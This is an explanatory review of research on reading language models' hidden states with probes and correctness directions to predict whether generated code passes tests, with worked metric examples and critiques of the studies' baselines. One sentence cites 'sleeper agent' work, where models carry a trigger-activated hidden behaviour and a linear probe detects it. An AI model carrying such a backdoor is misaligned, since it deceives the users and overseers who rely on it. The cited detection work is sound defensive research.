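# Reading the correctness of generated code from a language model's internal computations

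## Functional correctness and the signals inside a model

A language model writes a program as it writes any other text, by repeatedly computing how probable each possible next fragment is and picking one. Much of the resulting code reads naturally and runs without an error, but some of it does not do what the user asked. People normally find out by running the program on tests, or by having a person or another model read it. Since about 2025, researchers have also recorded the numbers that a model computes internally while it writes or reads a program, and checked whether those numbers can be used to tell working programs from faulty ones. How reliable this method is remains an open question. It requires access to a model's parameters, so nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models (models that anyone can download) of 2 to 30 billion parameters, writing short programs. The results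 may not carry over to larger models or longer code.

A language model can assign a higher probability to a wrong program than to a correct one. In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025) give an example in which the task is to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list of whole numbers, counting from zero. For the list [5, 8, 7, 1], the even positions hold 5 and 7, so the answer is 12. The first program loops over `range(1, len(lst), 2)`, so it reads the 8 and 1 at positions 1 and 3 and returns 1. The second keeps a number only if `idx%2==0 and x%2==1`, and returns 12. The researchers found that CodeLlama 7B, a code model with 7 billion parameters, gave the wrong program the higher probability. Asking the model to state its confidence in each program did not rank the correct one first either. A score computed from the model's internal numbers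 did, according to a follow-up by Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*. This single example is weak evidence, since one could probably find a pair of programs that favors any score.

### What counts as correct

Functional correctness means that a program does what its specification asks, regardless of speed or readability. Nobody can run a program on every possible list of integers, so researchers run it on a few inputs, compare the outputs with the expected ones, and call the program correct if they all match. According to Ribeiro and Devanbu, HumanEval (164 short Python problems, including the odd-elements task) has an average of 7.8 tests per problem, and BigCodeBench (1,140 tasks that call external software libraries) has 5.6.

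The faulty program above correctly returns 3 on the list [3, 3] and 0 on [2, 4], so a test suite with only those two lists would pass it. If the tests are sound, a failed test proves that a program is faulty, but passing every test only makes it likely that the program is correct. Some programs labelled "correct" are therefore faulty, and any method that learns from those labels inherits the error. The comparison with tests and LLM judges covers how often this happens.

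### What a model computes while it writes

The model first splits its prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or, in code, symbols such as brackets. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer does two things. An attention step brings in information from earlier positions, so that the vector at `lst[i]` can come to reflect the `range` in the loop above it. A small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both steps add their result to the vector and do not replace it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write this as follows, leaving out some rescaling:

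h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′)

A hidden state is the vector h(ℓ) at one layer ℓ and one token position. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. The probability of a program is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Researchers usually correct this for length, because each additional token lowers the product. Such scores are a form of output confidence.

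A model's hidden states contain far more data than its output. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has 36 layers and hidden states of 2,560 numbers each. Generating a 200-token program therefore produces 7,200 hidden states, or about 18 million numbers. A researcher has to choose which hidden states to read, and the choice of position determines what the reading can measure.

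Di Cicco read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. That state depends only on the prompt, so if the model then writes ten candidate programs for the same problem, all ten share it. A reading at this point can predict that the model will tend to fail on a problem, but it cannot pick the good candidate out of the ten. The experiments on predicting failure in advance, discussed later, show this limit as the difference between pooled and within-problem AUROC.

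Internal signals can also be read while the model is generating the code. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this line by line in *CodeCircuit*, using attribution graphs, which trace how internal features contribute to the model's next output. Other methods read the signals once the program is complete. They commonly use either the last token, because attention has had access to everything before it, or an average over all the tokens of the answer. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) compared different positions in *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations*, reasoning that useful signals can sit at several tokens of the output or of the input before it.

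Ribeiro and Devanbu instead ran a separate pass. They put a finished program and its task into a new prompt, ran the model over that text without generating anything, and read the hidden state at the last token. Running a model over exactly the text it has just written would reproduce the hidden states it had while writing, so the benefit of a separate pass is that researchers can change the surrounding text, for instance by mentioning correctness in the prompt. It also works on code from any source. In their main experiment the wrong programs came from other models, so they measured the model's hidden states while reading code, which may differ from those while writing it.

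### What a probe can show

The usual instrument for reading a hidden state is a probe, a small classifier. A researcher collects hidden states for many programs, labels each one as pass or fail, and fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that

p = σ(w·h + b)

comes out near 1 for the passing programs and near 0 for the failing ones. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The language model itself does not change during this. The researcher then applies the probe to programs that played no part in the fitting.

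That last step matters most. Di Cicco had 444 tasks, each with a hidden state of 2,560 numbers at any given layer. A linear probe with more weights than examples can fit almost any set of labels, including random ones, so a good fit on the training programs is not evidence that the hidden states encode correctness. *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov's (2021) critical review of the method, describes a further control from Hewitt and Liang, in which the same probe is trained on randomly assigned labels and its accuracy on them is subtracted from its accuracy on the real ones. Belinkov adds that this control suits properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to apply it to whole sentences. Correctness is a property of a whole program, so it is probably also unclear how to apply the control there.

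If a probe does well on new programs, the hidden states contain information that correlates with correctness, in a form that a simple formula can extract. But the model doesn't necessarily use this information. The researcher fits the probe after the model has been trained, and this procedure doesn't test what the later layers do with the hidden state. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, found on artificial data that networks can encode a property incidentally, and concluded that probe accuracy is a poor guide to what a network relies on.

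*From Brewing into Resolution* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap fairly directly for code, though for a different property, the program's output. The researchers gave models short Python programs that output a single digit. At every layer, they trained a linear probe to recover the digit from the hidden state. They also inserted the same hidden state into a prompt with the code removed and let the model's remaining layers produce an answer. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe first succeeded an average of 10.7 layers, or roughly 38% of the model's depth, before both methods succeeded at the same layer. This average is weak evidence on its own, because it leaves out programs where the two methods never succeeded at the same layer, and the gap is defined so that it cannot be negative. The results for nested function calls are more informative. As the calls went from one level deep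 to three, the probe could still recover the right digit at about the same layer, but the share of programs for which the model reached a usable form of the answer and kept it to the end fell from 61.1% to 2.5%.

How much this matters depends on the purpose. Barez and colleagues cite work on "sleeper agents", models with a hidden behaviour that a trigger activates, in which a simple linear probe detected the triggered state almost perfectly. Such a detector only needs the information to be present. The same is true of a probe that warns about faulty code, as long as the signal it detects continues to correlate with faults.

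### Measuring a score, and what the measurement is worth

A score that should be high for wrong programs might give four wrong programs 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five correct programs 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Here the positives are the four wrong programs and the negatives are the five correct ones, which gives 4 × 5 = 20 pairs. The wrong programs with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 each outrank all five correct programs, the one at 0.6 outranks four, and the one at 0.3 outranks two. The wrong program therefore ranks higher in 5 + 5 + 4 + 2 = 16 of the 20 pairs, an AUROC of 0.80. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

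FPR@95 is the share of negatives wrongly flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the positives. With only four wrong programs, that means catching all four, so the threshold has to drop to 0.3. Three of the five correct programs also score at least 0.3, so FPR@95 is 60%. A respectable AUROC can therefore come with many false alarms, including on real data. For Python, He and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.799 and an FPR@95 of 77.8%, with incorrect lines as the positives, so catching 95% of the incorrect lines would also mean flagging more than three quarters of the correct ones. Each study's choice of positive class is worth checking, because swapping the classes and reversing the score to match leaves AUROC unchanged but can change FPR@95, which would become 50% in the example.

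Neither measure depends on how common wrong programs are. The practical value of a flag does. Suppose a detector catches 95% of wrong programs and flags 60% of correct ones, and apply it to 1,000 programs:

| Wrong programs in 1,000 | Flagged | Share of flagged that are wrong | Not flagged | Share of unflagged that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 810 | 70% | 190 | 16% |
| 300 | 705 | 40% | 295 | 5% |
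| 100 | 635 | 15% | 365 | 1% |

The top row is close to Di Cicco's data, where 266 of 444 first attempts failed. The bottom row represents easier tasks or a stronger model. The detector is the same in both rows, but 85% of its alarms are false in the bottom row.

Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is misleading when one outcome is rare. *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026) includes a probe for an outcome with 17 positive examples. Its best accuracy was 84.0%, the same as a rule that always gave the more common answer. In Di Cicco's experiment, the model retried the tasks it had failed, and the first retry succeeded in 5.3% of cases, so always predicting failure would have been right about 95% of the time without using any hidden states.

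### Existence, meaning and use

An AUROC well above 0.5 on new programs shows that a signal exists for the model and tasks tested, but it is harder to establish that the signal is about correctness. The two odd-elements programs differ in more than the fault. As Ribeiro and colleagues point out, the wrong one uses a loop and a running total where the right one uses a single expression, and the two also use different variable names and different ways of testing whether a number is odd. The right program is also the benchmark's reference solution, while a language model wrote the wrong one. A score that separates many such pairs might reflect any of these differences. Ribeiro and Devanbu leave open whether their signal reflects the logic of the code or more superficial patterns that tend to accompany correct code.

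Length can also confound probes that read hidden states at the end of the prompt. In Di Cicco's data, prompt length alone predicts success with an AUROC of 0.657. Hidden states at that point also carry information about the length of the coming answer. In one experiment in *How Much is Left?* (2026), a probe on the last prompt token of Qwen3-32B predicted output length on school mathematics problems with an average error of 49.5 tokens, compared with 69.9 for a constant guess. If long answers fail more often, a probe could predict correctness from length. Such a probe would still be somewhat useful for spotting hard problems, but it might well stop working on a new set of tasks where length and failure are no longer correlated.

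Whether a signal is good enough depends on what it is used for. Choosing which of ten candidates to try first requires only that the ranking be better than chance, and a mistake does little harm if tests follow. Accepting code without running it requires that few of the programs the signal leaves unflagged be wrong. Changing the hidden states to make the model write better code also requires that later layers use the signal, which a probe score cannot establish.

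## OPENIA and AutoProbe: classifiers trained on hidden states

In January 2025, researchers at Vietnam National University in Hanoi published OPENIA, a method that uses a single hidden state to predict whether a program is correct. In October 2025, the same group published AutoProbe, which combines several hidden states and learns how much weight to give each one. A 2026 master's thesis found that selecting hidden states this way brings little benefit.

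### How OPENIA works

*Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations* covers five open-weight code models: DeepSeek Coder with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, Code Llama with 7 and 13 billion, and Magicoder with 7 billion. Each model wrote ten candidate solutions to every task in the HumanEval, MBPP and DevEval benchmarks. MBPP has 500 short Python problems similar to HumanEval's. DevEval has 1,825 tasks in which the model has to add a function to an existing software project. The researchers labeled each candidate correct or incorrect using the benchmarks' tests.

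While a model generated its answer, the researchers recorded the hidden state of the last token at the last layer. They trained a separate probe for each model, using a small neural network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, which can detect patterns that a linear probe would miss. Training takes about a minute, and scoring a program takes 0.6 milliseconds.

In the easiest test, the probe was trained on 90% of a benchmark's tasks and predicted whether candidate programs for the other 10% were correct. Its accuracy was 73% for the smaller DeepSeek Coder, 79% for the larger one, 75% for Code Llama 7B and 78% for Code Llama 13B. The researchers also trained classifiers on the text of the finished programs, using CodeBERT and CodeT5+, two older models that turn code into vectors. The better of these was 5 to 11 percentage points less accurate than OPENIA. This suggests that the hidden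 states contain information that is hard to get from the code alone. But the text classifiers received only the program and not the task, so part of OPENIA's advantage may come from information about the task in the hidden states.

### What OPENIA's accuracy is worth

In the other tests, the researchers trained the probe on MBPP and tested it on HumanEval, or both trained and tested it on DevEval. The table compares the results with a rule that always gives the more common answer. The shares come from the researchers' counts for each whole benchmark, so they may differ slightly from the shares in the DevEval test portion.

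| Model | More common outcome, HumanEval | OPENIA accuracy | Wrong programs, DevEval | OPENIA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 53% (correct) | 66% | 88% | 86% |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 79% (correct) | 65% | 75% | 75% |
| Code Llama 7B | 61% (wrong) | 69% | 80% | 81% |
| Code Llama 13B | 59% (wrong) | 64% | 84% | 81% |
| Magicoder 7B | 73% (correct) | 56% | 76% | 77% |

On HumanEval, the probe was more accurate than the constant rule for three models, but less accurate by 14 points for DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and by 17 points for Magicoder. On DevEval, the two were about equally accurate, so an accuracy of 86% there is not evidence that the probe is a useful detector.

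Accuracy does hide some of the signal on DevEval. The F1 score combines precision (the share of programs the probe labels positive that really are positive) and recall (the share of positives that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

OPENIA reports a weighted F1, which averages the F1 for correct programs and the F1 for wrong ones in proportion to how common each class is. For DeepSeek Coder 6.7B on DevEval, the probe scores 0.73, while always answering "wrong" would score about 0.64, so the probe does recognise some of the correct programs. For DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, the probe scores only slightly higher than always answering "wrong", at 0.83 compared with about 0.82.

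The researchers attribute the weaker results on HumanEval to its prompt template, which differs from MBPP's and so changes the hidden states. In a preliminary experiment, training on a mixture of prompt formats raised accuracy from 68% to 72%. Another possible cause is that DeepSeek Coder 6.7B's pass rate rose from 63% on MBPP to 79% on HumanEval. A threshold that suits MBPP may therefore be too strict for HumanEval, even if the probe still ranks programs well. AUROC would help separate these explanations because it does not depend on a threshold, but the researchers report only accuracy, precision, recall and F1.

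It is also unclear how much the probe detects whether a candidate is correct rather than whether a task is easy. When the researchers divided HumanEval by difficulty, as judged by the models, OPENIA did better on easy and hard tasks than on medium ones. Its F1 on easy tasks was 0.75, about 25% higher than on medium tasks. They suggest this is because a model's confidence is less distinct at medium difficulty. But a probe that detected only difficulty would probably produce the same pattern, since a model's ten candidates are most likely to be a mix of right and wrong on medium tasks.

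A more direct test is to have the probe choose among candidates for the same task, so that it can't rely on differences in difficulty between tasks. Choosing the candidate that OPENIA scored highest out of several raised the pass rate by 4 to 6 percentage points on held-out tasks from the same benchmark, 1 to 2 points when the probe was trained on MBPP and tested on HumanEval, and 2 to 3 points on DevEval. These gains suggest that there is some signal within a task, though a fairly small one. However, the reported pass rates without selection are hard to reconcile with the dataset. For Code Llama 7B on HumanEval, the paper reports 60%, but only 644 of the model's 1,640 candidates (39%) passed.

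### AutoProbe: learning which hidden states to use

OPENIA uses the last token and last layer, but other choices gave better results. On the short problems, the best of the 32 layers was layer 28 for Magicoder, layer 16 for Code Llama 7B and layer 20 for DeepSeek Coder 6.7B. Within the last layer, the last token of the code did better than the last token of the whole answer, which often falls in a sentence of explanation after the code.

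Vu, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection*, argue from such differences that no fixed position suits every model. In their example, the task is to check whether a number is the difference of two squares. Code Llama 7B, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and Magicoder wrote nearly the same faulty function, which tests for a sum instead (`i*i + j*j == n`). OPENIA detected the fault in Code Llama's version but not in the other two. Code Llama's answer ended on the word "correctly" and the others ended on "False", so the probes were reading different tokens.

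AutoProbe collects hidden states from four positions: the first and last tokens of the answer, and the first and last tokens of the code. It does this at regularly spaced layers. In a 32-layer model, taking every fourth layer gives 8 × 4 = 32 hidden states. Each hidden state h(ℓ,i), at layer ℓ and position i, then receives a weight:

α(ℓ,i) = exp(w·h(ℓ,i)) / Σ exp(w·h)

The sum runs over all 32 states, so the weights add up to 1. AutoProbe learns the vector w together with the classifier, from the same pass and fail labels. (The published formula also adds a constant to every score, but this cancels out.) Each weight depends on the hidden state, so the weights can differ between programs. This weighting is separate from the attention inside the language model and much simpler.

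AutoProbe multiplies each hidden state by its weight and merges the results into one vector, for example by adding them up or by max pooling, which keeps the largest value for each coordinate. A classifier the same size as OPENIA's takes the merged vector as input.

Vu and colleagues tested AutoProbe on OPENIA's five models and on Code Gemma 7B. When they trained on MBPP and tested on HumanEval, AutoProbe's accuracy averaged 67% over the six models, compared with 64% for OPENIA. The difference ranged from a loss of 3 points for DeepSeek Coder 1.3B to a gain of 13 points for Magicoder, OPENIA's weakest case. Always giving the more common answer for each model would average 64%. On DevEval, the average rose from 80% with OPENIA to 82% with AutoProbe, which is about what always answering "wrong" would give. AutoProbe's largest gains over OPENIA were in a different task, predicting whether two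 static analyzers (tools that inspect code without running it) would find a security flaw. For Code Llama 13B, accuracy on that task rose from 75% to 88%. The paper's abstract mentions a gain of up to 111%, but that is over models judging their own code.

The researchers also compared AutoProbe with an "oracle" meant to show the best achievable result. A full search over every layer and token would take too much computation, so they tried only the four boundary tokens across layers, one hidden state at a time, and kept the best state for each model and setting. On HumanEval the oracle averaged 72% and beat AutoProbe for all six models. On DevEval the two had the same average. AutoProbe can beat the oracle, as it did for Magicoder on DevEval (81% against 78%), because it combines several hidden states while the oracle uses one.

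Vu and colleagues tested whether the learned weights matter by giving every hidden state equal importance instead. Accuracy for Code Gemma 7B on MBPP fell from 76% to 70%. This is only moderate evidence that the weights help, because the test set had about 50 tasks and the ten candidates for a task tend to succeed or fail together. How the vectors were merged mattered about as much. Accuracy was 79% with max pooling and 73% when the smallest values were kept. Using every token of the answer took 18 times as much memory as using the four boundary tokens and gave a lower F1.

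### A single token does as well in newer models

In the master's thesis *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (RheinMain University of Applied Sciences), Klassert (2026) repeated the single-token approach on four newer models: Qwen3-Coder, GPT-OSS-20B, Nemotron-3-Nano and Olmo 3.1 Instruct. Each model wrote ten answers to each of 1,055 competition-style problems from LiveCodeBench, which has about 17 tests per problem, and to each of the library tasks in BigCodeBench. Klassert discarded answers that contained no program and ran the models again over the saved text to obtain the last layer's hidden states. All answers to a problem went into the same data split, so the probe was never trained on a test problem.

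Most of the probes were ensembles of decision trees, which performed about as well as small neural networks. Using the hidden state at the last token of the code, the probes reached AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.90 on LiveCodeBench, with the highest for Qwen3-Coder, but only 0.64 to 0.73 on BigCodeBench.

Klassert then tried to improve on the best single token. Joining two hidden states, such as those of the first and last tokens, helped in some cases and hurt in others. Klassert also gave the hidden states of all tokens from the start of the code onward to an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence step by step. It beat the best single token in one of eight combinations of model and benchmark, by 0.001. With only the tokens at line ends, it did so in three of the eight, all on BigCodeBench, by at most 0.027. For Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, keeping only the tokens where the model was most uncertain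 about what to write next lowered the AUROC from 0.903 to 0.877. Keeping the most certain tokens instead lowered it only to 0.896.

The signal seems to be spread over much of the answer. A probe trained and tested on randomly chosen tokens between the start of the code and the end of the answer still reached 0.82 for Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench. A probe on the first token of the answer, before the model had written any code, reached 0.86. Much of the 0.90 may therefore reflect how hard each problem is for the model. Difficulty would help predict correctness on LiveCodeBench, because the benchmark contains easy, medium and hard problems in roughly equal numbers.

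### Why the two results differ

AutoProbe improved on its baseline and the LSTM in Klassert's thesis did not, but these results conflict less than they appear to, mainly because the baselines differ. Vu and colleagues compared AutoProbe with a single position, fixed in advance for every model. Klassert compared the LSTM with the best of four positions for each model and benchmark, which is closer to Vu and colleagues' oracle. AutoProbe did not beat its oracle on short problems either. Both sets of results are compatible with one well-chosen hidden state being about as good as a learned combination, and with AutoProbe helping when the default position is a poor one.

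AutoProbe chooses among layers as well as tokens, while Klassert's thesis used only the last layer, so it gives no evidence about selecting layers. OPENIA's comparison suggests that much of the benefit could come from the choice of layer. An LSTM also has many more parameters to learn than AutoProbe's vector w, and the training set of roughly 630 problems may have been too small for it.

AutoProbe's comparison on short problems also involved a change of benchmark, unlike Klassert's comparison of sequence models. A combination of hidden states might be more robust to such a change. To settle this, someone would have to run AutoProbe and the best single-token probe on the same models, with the same splits.

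### Reading F1 together with the pass rate

The highest F1 in the thesis is 0.96, for Nemotron-3-Nano on LiveCodeBench. Klassert calculated F1 with correct programs as the positives. A rule that labels every program correct then has perfect recall, and its precision equals the pass rate p, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). The table compares this F1 with that of the probe on the last code token.

| Model, LiveCodeBench | Pass rate | F1 of always answering "correct" | F1 of the probe | AUROC of the probe |
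|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 87.5% | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 81.2% | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 58.4% | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct | 57.4% | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The models rank in the same order by F1 as by pass rate. Nemotron's F1 of 0.96 is only about 0.03 above the constant rule, whereas Qwen3-Coder's 0.85 is 0.11 above it. Qwen3-Coder has the slightly better probe by AUROC, which does not depend on the pass rate.

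Nemotron's pass rate is partly a result of how Klassert prepared the data. About half of Nemotron's answers contained no program, often because the model reached the 4,000-token limit while still reasoning, and Klassert excluded them. If these answers were mostly to hard problems, the remaining programs would be unusually likely to pass.

Klassert also compares the thesis's best F1 with the 0.83 reported for OPENIA, while acknowledging that the models and tasks differ. The measures differ too, because OPENIA's F1 is a weighted average over both classes. Always answering "correct" for Nemotron would score 0.82 by that measure, compared with 0.93 by the thesis's. OPENIA's 0.83 comes from DeepSeek Coder 1.3B on DevEval, where 88% of the programs are wrong.

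Someone deciding whether to trust a program also needs the probe's probabilities to be realistic. Klassert tested this on an existing set of Qwen3-Coder's answers to LiveCodeBench, measuring error as the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. The probe's error was 59% lower than that of a baseline that always predicts the average pass rate. The best of several methods that correct the model's output confidence had an error 47% lower than the baseline's. Some of the probe's lead could come from answers that contain no program, which this dataset includes and which a probe on the last token can probably recognise. On the thesis's own data, without such answers, the probe's error was 48% lower than the baseline's.

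### Finding the faulty line

Developers who are warned that a program is probably wrong still have to find the fault. Huang and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Risk Assessment Framework for Code LLMs via Leveraging Internal States* with a system called PtTrust. As Klassert describes it, PtTrust reads the hidden state at the end of each line and compresses it with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a few active features. The researchers trained the autoencoder without correctness labels, on code they had damaged by swapping or deleting lines. They then trained a classifier on a smaller set of labelled examples to identify risky lines from these features. They tested PtTrust mainly on code repair, translation and editing. Klassert questions whether swapping or deleting lines produces errors like those that models make, and notes that PtTrust uses early layers,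 while most other work finds middle and late layers more informative.

Klassert studied programs written from scratch and used the models' own mistakes. Nemotron-3-Nano tried up to four times to repair each wrong program that Qwen3-Coder or GPT-OSS-20B had written for LiveCodeBench, changing as little as possible. If a repair passed the tests, the lines it had changed were labelled faulty, or the nearest existing line if it had only added code. In a manual check of 100 labelled programs, the labels matched the location of the fault in nearly 90% of cases. The labels are still approximate, because a program can often be repaired in more than one place and Nemotron sometimes rewrote more than it needed to.

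The first task was to flag faulty lines in a mix of right and wrong programs. The second used only programs already known to be wrong. The table gives the results for Qwen3-Coder with the LSTM, which here read the tokens of one line at a time.

| Programs included | Share of lines that are faulty | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, and wrong with at most 3 faulty lines | 1.2% | 0.73 | 0.09 |
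| Right, and all wrong ones with a repair | 13.5% | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Only wrong ones with a repair | 41.6% | 0.74 | 0.65 |

For the lower two rows, Klassert adjusted the threshold to give the best F1. The AUROC hardly changes, so the probe ranks lines about equally well in all three settings. F1 rises with the share of faulty lines because more of a detector's alarms are false when faults are rare, as with whole programs. If a detector caught 70% of faulty lines and wrongly flagged 30% of good ones, under 3% of its alarms would be correct in the top row and about 62% in the bottom row. Even flagging every line would give an F1 of 0.59 in the bottom row.

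For the wrong programs, Klassert also ranked the lines by risk and checked whether the top three included a faulty one. In the best setting, they did for 81% of programs. Even apart from the share of faulty lines, this task is easier than flagging lines in a mixture of correct and wrong programs. Every program contains at least one fault, and finding any one counts as a success. The scores also only have to be in the right order within each program. If the probe scores every line of one program higher than every line of another, a common threshold will produce errors, but the ranking within each program stays the same.

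Choosing three lines at random would also often find a faulty one, so the 81% should be compared with that rate. In Qwen3-Coder programs where the repair changed more than three lines, about 60% of the lines count as faulty, and a random choice of three would include one of them more than nine times in ten. Where the repair changed three or fewer, about 8% of the lines count as faulty, and the chance is under one in four. Across both groups, random choice would succeed roughly two thirds of the time for Qwen3-Coder, and a similar calculation gives about half for GPT-OSS-20B. The ranking is therefore better than chance, but by less than the 81% suggests. The hit rate for programs with small faults would be more informative, because that is where developers most need help finding the line.

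Klassert proposes using the two kinds of probe in sequence, one to pick out programs that are probably wrong and the other to rank their lines. The 81% figure applies only if the first step makes no mistakes. If the first step flags a correct program, the second will still mark three lines as suspicious, and the developer will spend time checking code that works.

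## A correctness direction used to rank candidate programs

OPENIA and AutoProbe learn from programs labelled pass or fail, with all tasks mixed together. A correctness direction instead comes from pairs of programs for the same task, one correct and one incorrect, so that differences between tasks largely cancel out. In *Do LLMs Trust the Code They Write?*, Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025) used such a direction to choose between programs without running them. They and their co-authors, Claudio Spiess and Sarah Nadi, presented the work at the International Conference on Software Engineering in April 2026 as *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*.

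### How the method finds a direction

*Representation Engineering* (Zou et al., 2023) introduced the method, linear artificial tomography (LAT), to find directions for concepts such as truthfulness. For code, a researcher runs the model over a task with each of two finished programs in turn, records the last token's hidden state at every layer, and subtracts one program's hidden states from the other's. After repeating this for several tasks, the researcher centres the differences at each layer (subtracts their average from each one) and applies principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which they vary most, which gives one direction per layer.

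Suppose that hidden states had two numbers instead of thousands, and that there were four tasks:

| Task | Correct program | Wrong program | Order of subtraction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 3) | (2, 2) | correct − wrong | (3, 1) |
| 2 | (3, 5) | (2, 2) | correct − wrong | (1, 3) |
| 3 | (5, 2) | (2, 1) | wrong − correct | (−3, −1) |
| 4 | (2, 4) | (1, 1) | wrong − correct | (−1, −3) |

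The differences average (0, 0), so centring changes nothing. They vary most along the diagonal, and the first principal component is v = (0.71, 0.71). PCA could equally well return (−0.71, −0.71), so the labels have to settle the sign. A program's score is the dot product of v with its hidden state h:

s = v·h

In task 1, the correct program scores 0.71 × 5 + 0.71 × 3 = 5.7 and the wrong one scores 2.8. The correct program also scores higher in the other three tasks, so v keeps its sign. If two new candidates have hidden states (4, 5) and (7, 1), they score 6.4 and 5.7, so the first ranks higher. The score only ranks programs and has no threshold above which a program counts as correct.

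The order of subtraction matters. If all four differences were correct − wrong, their average would be (2, 2), and centring would remove what correct programs have in common. The remaining differences would be (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the resulting direction would rank the correct program higher in only two of the four tasks. A simpler method is to subtract the average hidden state of the wrong programs from that of the correct ones, which in the example gives (2, 2) and points along the useful diagonal.

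With real models, the researcher must also choose a layer. Ribeiro and Devanbu tried each layer's direction on a separate set of tasks and kept the one that most often scored the correct program higher than the incorrect one. Their prompts for finding the direction contained only the task and the code. When scoring new programs, they added an instruction to consider the amount of correctness in the code.

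### Picking the correct program out of four

Ribeiro and Devanbu built a multiple-choice test in which each task came with the benchmark's reference solution and three wrong programs written by other language models. For BigCodeBench, they used the 457 tasks that Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash had all failed, with one wrong program from each model. For HumanEval, they used 151 tasks, with wrong programs from three small models of 1 to 3 billion parameters.

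They read the hidden states of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: the general-purpose model Mistral and the code models Qwen2.5-Coder, CodeLlama and OpenCoder. In the main setting, they fitted the direction on 10% of a benchmark's tasks, chose the layer on another 10% and tested on the remaining 80%, repeating this over ten splits. This left 46 tasks for fitting on BigCodeBench and 15 on HumanEval.

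They also fitted directions on MBPP+, a version of MBPP, and on a synthetic set of 20 tasks. For MBPP+, they paired reference solutions with failed attempts by GPT-4. Llama-3.2-11B wrote the synthetic tasks, along with a correct and an incorrect solution to each. Each fit used 24 MBPP+ tasks or 5 synthetic tasks.

The table shows how often each method picked the reference solution. For stated confidence, the researchers asked the model either to rate the program on a seven-step scale or to answer true or false, and the table gives the better of the two results.

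| Benchmark and model | Output probability | Stated confidence | Direction fitted on same benchmark | Fitted on MBPP+ | Fitted on synthetic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench, Mistral | 5.7% | 28.9% | 51.1% | 47.8% | 33.0% |
| BigCodeBench, Qwen | 5.0% | 41.1% | 54.4% | 40.2% | 12.2% |
| BigCodeBench, CodeLlama | 4.8% | 24.7% | 50.3% | 25.8% | 22.2% |
| BigCodeBench, OpenCoder | 6.4% | 27.3% | 56.3% | 29.5% | 30.5% |
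| HumanEval, Mistral | 21.3% | 40.6% | 49.3% | 39.9% | 38.1% |
| HumanEval, Qwen | 36.8% | 7.0% | 60.7% | 39.6% | 63.0% |
| HumanEval, CodeLlama | 21.3% | 28.9% | 41.4% | 32.2% | 25.5% |
| HumanEval, OpenCoder | 36.5% | 31.0% | 44.0% | 35.1% | 47.8% |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time on average, but the researchers' random baseline was right 27.5% of the time on BigCodeBench and 30.6% on HumanEval, probably because they drew it only once. The direction fitted on the same benchmark picked a wrong program about half the time, but for every model it beat the random baseline, output probability and stated confidence, each by a statistically significant margin.

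Accuracy usually fell when the direction came from other data. The worst case was Qwen on BigCodeBench with the synthetic set, where accuracy was 12.2%, less than half of what guessing would give. Part of this drop comes from choosing the layer using only five tasks. The same setup reached 39.4% with the layer that did best on the test tasks, although nobody could have known that layer in advance.

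The results also depend on the setup. Ribeiro and colleagues reproduced the original accuracies in their 2026 follow-up, but essentially the same method scored only 40 to 43% on BigCodeBench when they used a structured chat format instead of plain text for the prompts. Replacing PCA with the difference between the averages generally helped on both benchmarks. They point out that PCA can miss correctness if something else, such as length, varies more between the paired programs.

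No other setting worked best on every benchmark. On BigCodeBench, a difference-of-averages direction reached 71 to 77% with hidden states averaged over the whole program, and 48 to 54% with only the last token. On HumanEval, the last token did better, at 65 to 75% compared with 50 to 64% for the average. Using a correctness direction on new tasks therefore requires labelled examples to choose the settings as well as to fit the direction.

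### Correctness or authorship

The correct program in the four-option test is always the reference solution and the wrong ones are model-written, as in the odd-elements example. The pairs used to fit the direction follow the same pattern, except in the synthetic set, so it could score well just by separating programs by authorship or style.

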